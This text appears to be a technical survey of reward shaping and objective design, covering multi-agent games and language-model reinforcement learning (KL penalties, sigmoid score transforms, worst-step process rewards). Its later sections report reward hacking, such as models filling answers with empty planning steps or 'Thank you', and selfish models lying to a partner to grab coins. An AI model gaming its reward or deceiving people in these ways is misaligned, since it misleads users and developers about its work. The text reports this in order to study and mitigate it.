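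Abboud and Gal prove that a replacement reward preserves the Nash equilibria if, for each agent and any fixed policies of the others, it ranks all runs in the same order as the task reward. A network trained on samples can only approximate this ranking. The proof also requires a deterministic environment, and it fails if the other agents act randomly, as the trained agents in these experiments do. As in the square-root lottery, two rewards that rank all runs in the same order can still lead an agent to different choices when the outcome is random, which it is here because a teammate's moves are random.

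Learned shaping does not always help. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, gave each of three agents its own shaping network, trained only on what that agent could observe. The agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. They scored −24.20, about the same as the −23.19 of independent agents without learned shaping, while agents that shared information during training scored 1.92. This is weak evidence for a fundamental limit because it comes from one task and three random seeds, and the best-scoring agents covered the fewest landmarks. The task reward only penalises distance and collisions, so the positive score of 1.92 must include hand-made bonuses.

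In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had a language model rewrite the reward code for teams in Overcooked, a cooking game. In one kitchen, a counter separates the two chefs, so one must pass ingredients to the other. A correct soup earns a reward of 20. The game's built-in shaping gives a chef smaller rewards for putting an ingredient in the pot or picking up a useful dish or a cooked soup.

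With the built-in rewards, the chefs delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all of them worthless, because picking up any cooked soup earned a reward of 5. Another flaw was that the chef who supplied the ingredients earned nothing for doing so. When Urgun and Gungor kept the same rewards but split them equally between the chefs, the average score rose from 0.4 to 65.6.

Their method measures which actions a reward encourages and who receives the credit, and gives these measurements to the language model. The resulting code scored 87.2 in this kitchen, compared with 37.3 for the same model without the measurements. A simpler method, which shows the model training results and asks for a revision, scored 65.1. With twice as much training, the gap between the two methods narrowed to 168.0 versus 163.1.

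The new rewards are not potential-based, so no theorem guarantees that they preserve the game's equilibria. Urgun and Gungor chose among candidates by comparing the task reward that the trained teams earned. In the version they selected, putting an ingredient in the pot earned 4.5 for the cook and 1.5 for the supplier. Giving all 6 to the cook left the team's total reward for each event unchanged, but the score fell by 67.7 points, to 0.4, because the supplier largely stopped passing ingredients. This result applies to agents that each learn from their own reward. If both agents learned from the team's total, the two versions would give them the same signal.

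## Giving an agent a stake in what others receive

Since potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, a designer who wants cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has to change what the agents maximise. The simplest way is to have an agent maximise

own payoff + α × other player's payoff.

With α = 0 the agent is selfish, and with α = 1 it values both payoffs equally.

### How large α must be

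With the previous section's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the new objective gives the row player these values.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3α | 0 + 4α |
| Defect | 4 + 0α | 1 + α |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 + 3α > 4, so α must exceed 1/3. Against a defector, it is better if 4α > 1 + α, which gives the same threshold because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Once α exceeds 1/3 for both players, each does best to cooperate whatever the other does, and mutual cooperation replaces mutual defection as the only Nash equilibrium.

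The designer can make this change in the reward or in the objective. Adding α times the other agent's reward to the reward at every step gives the same expected total as adding α times the other agent's expected return to the objective, if both use the same discount factor.

An agent with α above 1/3 cooperates with everyone. A selfish partner will defect, getting 4 while the agent gets 0. Further training on the same objective won't correct this, because the agent's objective is higher when it is exploited. With α = 1, for example, the objective is 4 when a defector exploits the agent and 2 when both defect.

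Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, measured a similar disadvantage with language models. In their game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins over several rounds. Each round, a coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the players must exchange messages to find out who values the coins more. They earn the most in total if they tell the truth and the player who values the coins more takes them all. Two models trained on the sum of both rewards earned 49.9 each per round, while two models each trained on its own reward earned 27.5 each. A model trained on the sum earned 17.5 against a selfish one, which earned 50.6.

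### Stag hunts

In some games, an agent can earn more by caring about what its partner receives, even if the partner is selfish. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies games in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. A forager always gets 1 and two hunters get 2 each, but a lone hunter does badly. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to forage.

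Suppose a lone hunter gets −2. A selfish player who expects its partner to hunt with probability p gets 2p − 2(1 − p) on average from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is above 0.75. With α = 1, hunting together is worth 4, foraging together is worth 2, and any mismatch is worth −2 + 1 = −1. The player now hunts if p is above 0.375. Both equilibria remain, but the player can hunt with much less confidence that its partner will too. Once it hunts more often, a selfish partner can learn that hunting earns more reward than foraging.

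Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in a Stag Hunt, raising either player's weight on the other's payoff widens the range of starting beliefs that lead both players to hunt. When they trained pairs of agents with a policy-gradient method, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

The effect was less reliable in larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer arranged five agents in a star, with the four outer agents each playing only with the central one. Making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all five would hunt. When all five played with one another, making one agent prosocial had little effect. In another five-player game, a project's success depended on the lowest effort any agent put in, and coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

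The effect also depended on what the agents came across while exploring. In one grid game, the stag moved towards the nearest agent, so agents often touched it alone and learned to keep away. Making one agent prosocial did little there. It helped more in a plant-harvesting game, where a young plant gave 1 to the agent that picked it and a mature plant gave 2 to both agents. Agents moving at random often picked mature plants, so they had early evidence that waiting was worthwhile.

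Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that adding a partner's rewards can slow an agent's learning by making its learning signal noisier. If the partner does not adapt, the agent does better by optimising only its own reward.

### Envy and guilt

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed an objective in 1999 that depends on which player is ahead. For two players it is

U = own − a × max(other − own, 0) − b × max(own − other, 0).

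The weight a measures envy, the dislike of being behind, and the weight b measures guilt, the dislike of being ahead. In larger groups, each penalty is an average over the other players.

In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt lowers the value of defecting against a cooperator from 4 to 4 − 4b, so the agent cooperates with a cooperator if b is above 1/4. Against a known defector, cooperating is worth −4a and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects, whereas an agent with a high α would cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria when b is above 1/4, as in the stag hunt.

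Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, applied the idea to groups of five learning agents. Agents in these games receive rewards at different times, so comparing them step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues instead compared smoothed rewards, which each agent could observe for the whole group:

new smoothed reward = γλ × old smoothed reward + current reward.

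The setting λ controls how quickly past rewards fade. The results were strongest with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. This guilt weight can be much smaller than the 1/4 needed in the one-shot dilemma because smoothing makes each reward count many times. If γλ is 0.95, then, ignoring discounting, each extra apple gives an agent that stays ahead of the others a total penalty of 0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1, which cancels the apple's reward of 1.

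The agents played two games, in both of which they could also pay 1 to fine another agent 50.

- In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. With five guilty agents, two of them cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help.
- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. A single envious agent among the five was enough to protect the apples, because it fined agents that picked too many. The fines used up much of what the group gained. Guilt helped only a little.

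Delaying the guilt or envy signal removed its benefit. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these penalties work partly by warning agents early about the harm from overpicking, which would otherwise reach them much later. In this respect, the new objective acts like a shaping reward.

Guilt has a weakness similar to that of a high α. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because guilt produced cooperation only when most or all of the group had it.

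### Taking the weight from human data

Designers usually set such weights by trial and error. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure one instead. They used data from 40 participants who had chosen between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. In some rounds the participant's choice also affected a partner, and in others the partner chose for both. Participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100 every few rounds.

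Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves. The answer was 1.118 points, and they used this number as the weight w in a new reward for the agent making the choice:

own payoff − w × (partner's shortfall below the lottery's average).

The penalty applies only if the agent picks the lottery. Suppose the lottery's outcomes lie 15 above and 15 below its average. The partner's shortfall then averages 7.5, so an agent with w = 1.118 should pick the lottery only if its average beats the safe payment by more than about 8.4.

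| Guilt weight w | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48.4% |

The fitted weight came closest to human behaviour, but there is little reason to credit the happiness data for this. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with a weight several times larger. The estimate also depends on the rating scale. If people had given the same answers on a scale from 0 to 10, the weight would have been about 0.11, and the agents would presumably have behaved much like the selfish ones. Mehta and Shah trained only one pair of agents for each weight. The weight comes from people's ratings, not from the brain scans taken while they chose.

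### Rewarding an agent less after recent success

Prosocial and envious agents need to know what others receive. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, avoid this by making an agent's reward depend on its own recent success:

new reward = R × F(reward received in the last W steps).

In the version they recommend, F is 1 when the recent reward is at most τ and 0 otherwise. With τ = 2 and W = 5, an agent that has collected three apples in the last five steps gets nothing for a fourth, so it has no reason to pick another until an earlier apple drops out of the count.

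Sun and colleagues tested this in a game where one agent moved twice as fast as the other. The slower agent collected more apples than it did with ordinary rewards, though the agents' combined total tended to fall. When apples were scarce, the faster agent still took most of them. Sun and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the faster agent to hold back only when it already had enough.

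The method helps others only if they can use what the agent leaves behind. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent has no recent rewards to reduce, so it still defects. Multiplying rewards by F can also undo the guarantee for potential-based shaping. In a second, prey-chasing game, Sun and colleagues added a potential-based bonus for getting closer to the prey and multiplied both it and the task reward by F. Because F changes during a run, the bonuses no longer cancel out.

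### Others' rewards now, or their prospects later

An agent can also affect others after it has finished its own task, for example by leaving a shared tool where nobody can reach it. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore propose two kinds of reward. The first adds the rewards that others are likely to be receiving at each step:

α₁ × own reward + Σ αᵢ × expected reward of agent i.

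The second adds a single payment when the agent's run ends:

γα₂ × E[V(final state)],

where V is the return that others can expect from the state the agent leaves behind.

| | Others' rewards at each step | Others' expected value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| When the others act | At the same time as the agent | After the agent has finished |
| What the agent must know | The likely reward functions of the others | The likely value functions of whoever comes next |
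| Other assumptions | The others follow fixed policies | The others follow fixed policies, and the agent can tell when its run has ended |

The second kind does not require the agent to know how many others there are or what they can do. But a value function combines what someone wants, how they will act and how the environment will respond, so the designer needs a way to estimate all of that beforehand.

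Suppose a worker robot has finished with the only key to a factory. Putting it back takes two extra steps, each with a reward of −1, and raises the next worker's expected return by 10. If the robot gives that return a weight of α₂ and there is no discounting, it puts the key back when 10α₂ > 2, so α₂ must be above 0.2.

This final reward is much like the leftover potential that Grześ's rule removes from shaping rewards, but here the designer keeps it in order to change which policy is best. It can also give an agent a reason never to finish. If others will do badly whatever the agent does, the agent avoids a negative final reward by continuing forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish from any state.

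They also describe a version that replaces V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(initial state). The agent then loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but gains nothing for leaving them better off. Another version uses the lowest of the possible value functions, to guard against rare disasters.

### Why a self-interested agent would agree

A designer who controls every agent can give them all a high α, but independent designers have less reason to do so. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that such preferences "may not be rational to adopt" for self-interested agents. In stag hunts, a prosocial agent can earn more itself, which partly answers the objection. But in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that adopts an α above 1/3 while its partner stays selfish earns 0 instead of 1.

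Willis and colleagues propose that agents sign a contract to transfer part of their actual rewards. If each player keeps a share s and gives the rest to the other, a player receives

s × own payoff + (1 − s) × other player's payoff.

Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 4s. Against a defector, cooperating gives 4(1 − s) and defecting gives 1. Cooperating is better in both cases if s is below 3/4, so each player must give the other more than a quarter of its reward. This matches the earlier threshold, because a player who keeps 3/4 of its own payoff and receives 1/4 of the other's weighs the two in the ratio 1 to 1/3.

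The table shows what the players receive if each signs away 30%, with the row player first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
| Defect | 2.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, selfish players cooperate and each earn 3 instead of 1, so both have a reason to sign it. The contract also protects a player who cooperates with a defector, because that player still receives 1.2, whereas an agent with a high α would receive nothing.

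A 30% contract has to bind both players. If only one of them transferred 30%, both would still defect and receive 0.7 and 1.3. A larger one-sided transfer can benefit both players. If one player gives away 35%, the other does best to cooperate. The first player then defects, and they receive 2.6 and 1.4. Both do better than under mutual defection, but their total is lower than under mutual cooperation.

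With more players, the share of its reward that each player must give up depends on who affects whom. Willis and colleagues compare two versions of the dilemma for three players, in which a player can get 1 for itself by defecting or give the others 3 in total by cooperating. If the others split the 3 equally, each player can keep at most 3/5 of its own reward. If the whole 3 goes to the next player in a circle, each player can keep 3/4, as long as it transfers the remaining quarter to the player whose cooperation it depends on.

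Matarić's robots shared reinforcement because she programmed them to. Independent agents would need a way to enforce the contract and a form of reward they all value equally.

### Anticipating how the other agent learns

A designer can also encourage cooperation without changing anyone's payoffs, by having an agent consider how its behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. The method LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), does this. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and J₁ and J₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase J₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as fixed. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) sets out, a LOLA agent works with its return after the other agent's next learning step:

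J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇J₂),

where ∇J₂ is the direction in which the other agent would change θ₂ to raise its own return, and η is the size of its step. That direction depends on θ₁, so the first agent can influence it.

Suppose an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9 plays tit for tat, copying the other player's last move. The other player earns 30 by always cooperating and 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 by always defecting, so it has a strong incentive to learn to cooperate. If the agent always defected, the other player would learn to defect too. LOLA takes into account how an agent's behaviour affects what the other player learns. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit for tat, while independent learners kept defecting. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this result surprised the researchers.

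*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three weaknesses of LOLA. It assumes that the agent knows the other's learning rule, its estimates are noisy, and it looks only one learning step ahead. Piche and colleagues add that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. They instead adapted a later method, Advantage Alignment.

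This method works with *advantages*, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent's average from the same situation. An ordinary policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if its advantage A₁ is positive. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + w × A₂,

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage and w is proportional to a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. If the agent has been doing well, w is positive and training favours actions that help the other agent. If it has been doing badly, w is negative and training favours actions that hurt the other agent.

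Advantage Alignment's objective looks like the one with α, except that the weight changes with how the agent has fared. This difference affects the equilibria, since a fixed α above 1/3 creates a new equilibrium in the one-shot dilemma, whereas *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) notes that Advantage Alignment preserves a game's Nash equilibria. Advantage Alignment can still lead to cooperation in repeated games, where conditional cooperation is already an equilibrium.

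In Trust-and-Split, models trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6 each when playing together, less than the 49.9 earned by models trained on the sum of rewards. But they did much better than those models against a selfish model, earning 26.2 to the selfish model's 30.0. Piche and colleagues also trained selfish models against fixed opponents. The selfish models learned to cooperate with an opponent trained with Advantage Alignment, but learned to take more than their share when playing against GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more.

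Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and training broke down in all three runs with a model from another family. The method needs access to the other agent's advantages, but only during training.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without any such term. Each agent maximised its own reward in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen strategies that reacted only to the previous round. Nobody told it which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to infer this during the game and adapt.

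Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to this ability to adapt. They first trained an agent to adapt to its opponents, then froze it and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned *extortion*, which means pushing its partner to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the reward. When two extortionate agents then trained together, each pushed the other into cooperating more. When Weis and colleagues told agents whom they were facing, or trained them only against another learner, the agents ended up defecting.

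### When caring about the other player changes nothing

Suppose two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if their choices differ. Both matching pairs are equilibria, and High-High is better for both players.

Because the players always receive the same amount, counting the other's payoff multiplies every value by 1 + α.

| | Other player chooses High | Other player chooses Low |
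|---|---|---|
| High | 2(1 + α) | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 1 + α |

For any positive α, a player whose partner chooses Low still does best to choose Low, so Low-Low remains an equilibrium. Whatever α is, a player still chooses High if it thinks the chance of its partner doing so is above 1/3. In the stag hunt, α = 1 halved this threshold because a lone hunter and its partner received different amounts. Here, both players always receive the same amount, so envy and guilt have no effect, and transferring rewards only swaps equal sums.

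Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, proves more generally that no weighting of the players' payoffs, with or without envy and guilt, can remove the Low-Low equilibrium while keeping High-High. An α below −1 would remove Low-Low but also High-High.

*Team reasoning* solves the problem by having each player ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what my partner will do?" The player finds the best combination of actions for the group and then does its part. In this game that is High-High, so the player chooses High. Experiments have found that people generally do the same.

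In the prisoner's dilemma, a team reasoner that wants the highest total payoff cooperates, since mutual cooperation gives a total of 6. This makes the team reasoner as easy to exploit as an agent with a high α.

### Team reasoning as a change of payoffs

Many supporters of team reasoning hold that no credible change of payoffs could reproduce it. Duijf argues that one can, if players care about which group action they are taking part in. Duijf's objective is

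x × own payoff + y × best group result still possible given own action,

where x and y are the weights a player puts on its own payoff and on doing its part. If the group result in the High-Low game is the payoff that both players receive, choosing High leaves a result of 2 possible and choosing Low leaves at most 1.

| | Other player chooses High | Other player chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2x + 2y | 2y |
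| Low | y | x + y |

If y is greater than x, High is better whatever the other player does, and High-High is the only equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the group result is the total payoff, the highest possible total is 6 if a player cooperates and 4 if they defect. Cooperating is then better whenever y is more than half of x.

Unlike α, envy and guilt, this transformation depends on more than what the players receive. When their choices differ, both get 0, but the player who chose High values the outcome at 2y and the one who chose Low values it at y. In reinforcement-learning terms, this amounts to a bonus for choosing High. The designer has to know the best joint plan to set that bonus, but needs only the other player's payoffs to use α.

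Duijf's proof covers games with a single best joint plan. If High-High and Low-Low both had a payoff of 2, the bonus would be the same for both actions, so it would not help the players coordinate. The proof also shows only that the bonus leads to the same actions as team reasoning. Duijf leaves open whether a player could work out what is best for the group without some team reasoning.

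## Changing rewards and changing objectives in language-model training

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it with reinforcement learning, a developer gives it a prompt, lets it write one or more responses and scores each one. The score comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's comparisons of responses, or from a checker, such as a program that compares a final answer with the correct one. A policy-gradient method such as PPO or GRPO then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state and the score is the reward.

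Developers change this recipe by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point, transforming the reward model's scores, judging a chain of reasoning by its worst step, or training the model to succeed at least once in several attempts. Each of these changes can alter the ranking of policies, regardless of where in the code it is implemented.

### A penalty for drifting

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when a language model is trained only to maximise expected reward, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring response every time. This problem would arise even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, so a better reward model does not solve it.

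The usual remedy is to maximise

E[r] − β KL(π, π_ref),

where r is the score, π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, usually a copy made before reinforcement learning began. The *KL divergence* measures how far π has moved from the reference:

KL(π, π_ref) = E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

The average is over the responses y that π generates. It is zero if both models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises π for moving away from the other model.

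To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When we put this into the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

β log Z − β KL(π, π\*).

Training cannot change Z, so the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, that is, when π = π\*. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward responses.

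Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | Response A (reward 0) | Response B (reward 1) | Response C (reward 2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Best policy, β = 5 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| Best policy, β = 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 |
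| Best policy, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The penalty changes the ranking of policies. Always giving response C has the highest expected reward, but its divergence from the untrained reference model is log 10, or about 2.3. With β = 1, it scores 2 − 2.3 = −0.3, while the reference model scores 0.6.

### Why the penalty can sit in the reward

The same objective is the expected value of a modified reward, as Korbak and colleagues show:

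r(y) + β(log π_ref(y) − log π(y)).

An ordinary reward function assigns each response a fixed reward, whereas this one assigns a response less reward the more often the model gives it. In the example with β = 1, the best policy receives a modified reward of 0.84 for each of the three responses, so favouring one of them would not increase its expected modified reward.

No fixed reward could make that mixture the only best policy. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the responses, so always giving a single response with the highest reward would do at least as well. The penalty therefore changes the objective, even when a programmer subtracts it from the reward.

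Policy-gradient methods treat rewards as fixed numbers, and here they can safely do so. Changing the model's parameters affects the expected penalty in two ways: the model writes different responses, and the penalty on each response changes. The second effect averages out to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1:

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0.

An algorithm that ignores the second effect still moves in the right direction on average.

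*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that this argument depends on the formula for the penalty. Programs use sampled text to estimate the divergence token by token. With q = π_ref/π for a token, the two common estimates are K1 = −log q and K3 = q − 1 − log q. Both are correct on average, and K3 usually varies less. A programmer can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the *loss*, the formula that the software differentiates. If the estimate is in the loss, the software accounts for changes in the penalty on each response but not for changes in how likely the model is to write that response.

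| Estimate and position | Average effect on the update | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | A distorted penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | A penalty on a different divergence | Stable |

The last version is common in GRPO. Shah and colleagues compared it with K1 in the reward by training two models on mathematics problems, then testing them on other mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward did better on every test. The average relative gain was 6% in mathematics and 19% in the sciences for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit extended to subjects outside the training tasks, but it was larger there for only one of the two models. Exam scores are also weak evidence about other behaviour,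 such as honesty.

In large training runs, the model often trains on responses from a slightly older copy of itself. None of the four versions of the penalty then gives exactly the right update. Even so, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each kept training stable in cases where it broke down without a penalty.

### Adding to the score and multiplying it

Adding a constant C to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the response probabilities, because it multiplies each term π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β) and the normalising constant Z by the same factor, e^(C/β). The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Potential-based shaping is a special case of this if there is no discounting and the potential is zero when the response ends.

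*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) uses this fact to avoid needing a separate reward model. The best policy for a reward r satisfies r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The unknown β log Z cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can adjust the language model's probabilities directly to fit people's comparisons.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number preserves the ranking of policies under plain expected reward, but here it changes the best policy. Doubling every reward is like halving β, so the model moves farther from the reference. The best policy stays the same only if β is multiplied by the same factor, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes.

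### Bending the reward model's score

A reward model makes mistakes, and training reinforces responses that exploit those mistakes. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with that of a Las Vegas trip. The trained model praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length without comparing any prices. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which the score rises while the responses get worse.

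Fu and colleagues note that a KL penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes extreme errors. In the formula for π\*, a response's weight grows exponentially with its score, so one badly inflated score can make a response likely even if its reference probability is tiny.

They propose replacing the score with

sigmoid(r − r_ref), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

and r_ref is the score of a response from the reference model to the same prompt. The result lies between 0 and 1. It rises fastest when the two responses score about the same, which is where training starts, and flattens as the new response pulls ahead. It also has a natural meaning, because reward models usually learn from comparisons through this same formula. The new reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to the reference one.

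This method changes the reward and alters the ranking of policies in the same way as a square root. A model whose responses always score 1 above the reference gets a reward of 0.73. A model whose responses score 6 above or 1 below, with equal probability, has a higher average score of 2.5 but a lower average reward of 0.63. Fu and colleagues call the method reward shaping, but it fits what Bahrpeyma calls reward replacement, since it has no potential function and the transformed score replaces the original.

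The sigmoid also limits what the model can gain from very high scores. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, and one scores 5 above the reference response while the other scores 10 above. At that coefficient, the best policy favours the second by a factor of e^1000 with raw scores, but only about 3.8 with the sigmoid.

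Subtracting r_ref determines whether responses fall on the steep or the flat part of the sigmoid. Without the sigmoid, the subtraction would not change the best policy, because r_ref is constant for each prompt. Centred versions did consistently better in the experiments, and a single reference response was enough.

Fu and colleagues used PPO to train a small model, Gemma2-2B, on several versions of the score. Another language model then compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval and graded the trained model's conversations on MT-Bench.

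| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping also limits the reward at any moment, but its limits follow the running mean, so they can rise along with the exploited scores.

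The success of rescaling is harder to reconcile with the argument for a curve, because rescaling only shifts and shrinks the scores. Under plain expected reward, this would not change the ranking of policies, and with a KL penalty it acts like a larger β. Much of the benefit may therefore come from smaller rewards. In a separate test, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, but the benchmark comparison does not include raw scores with a stronger penalty. The curve did seem to help in longer training, since the rescaled version's win rate had fallen after a second pass through the data, while the sigmoid version's had held up.

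Results on other models were mixed. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with raw scores, while training with the sigmoid stayed stable. The sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no critic that large rewards could destabilise. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid, still below the 74% that DPO reached. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%). Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best version of a model that appears during training. Its main benefit is that the model keeps performing well for longer, so developers don't need to stop training at exactly the right moment.

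Two of the paper's authors also judged 200 pairs of responses. They preferred the trained model in 70% and 71.5% of cases, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

### Judging reasoning by its worst step

A checker that looks only at the final answer gives a model one reward for a long chain of reasoning. A *process reward model* scores every step, which gives more feedback but also more chances for exploitation. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of this exploitation on adding up the step rewards, and maximise the expected minimum instead:

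E[min(r₁, …, rₙ)].

An invented example shows how this changes the ranking.

| Response | Step rewards | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps of planning, then a wrong calculation | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.5 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| Two correct steps | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Under the sum, good-looking steps can make up for a mistake. Under the minimum, they can't.

Although this is a change of objective, Cheng and colleagues write it as a change to the rewards. They multiply each step's reward by a weight,

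e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σ e^(−rⱼ/T),

and leave the rest of the program alone. When T is small, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step, so the usual sum of the new rewards comes out close to the minimum of the old ones. With T = 0.1, the value they used, the first response in the table gets a total of −0.5 and the second gets 0.6. The program can calculate these rewards only once the response is complete, because each weight depends on every step, including later ones.

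Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of process rewards collapsed at step 25. The model learned to write planning steps that the process reward model scored highly, without solving the problem. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding rewards for correct final answers did not prevent the collapse.

Training with the minimum was stable for much longer, but the model began exploiting the step rewards at around step 270. It gave empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you." The process reward model scored each step without information about later steps, so it did not penalise a polite opening with nothing after it. Using the minimum does not discourage these responses, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

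| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Minimum of step rewards | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Minimum, plus final answers on a tenth of problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

The combined method's lead comes almost entirely from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two trained versions scored 60%. The gain in speed is clearer, because training with step rewards reached the same accuracy on another test in about 30% of the training steps.

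Switching from the sum to the minimum also changes the size of the rewards, because a sum can grow with the number of steps while a minimum stays within the range of a single reward. Cheng and colleagues count this as an advantage of the minimum, but it means some of the collapse may have come from large rewards. Training on the average step reward would help separate the two effects. *rePIRL* (2026) uses an average to limit reward hacking, but it does so when training the process reward model itself.

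Later work has not consistently adopted the minimum. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies a similar idea when training process reward models, and warns that reinforcement learning guided by such models remains vulnerable to reward hacking. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), by contrast, describes agents trained on a weighted sum of rewards for performance, speed and well-formed intermediate steps, in runs of up to 192,000 tokens.

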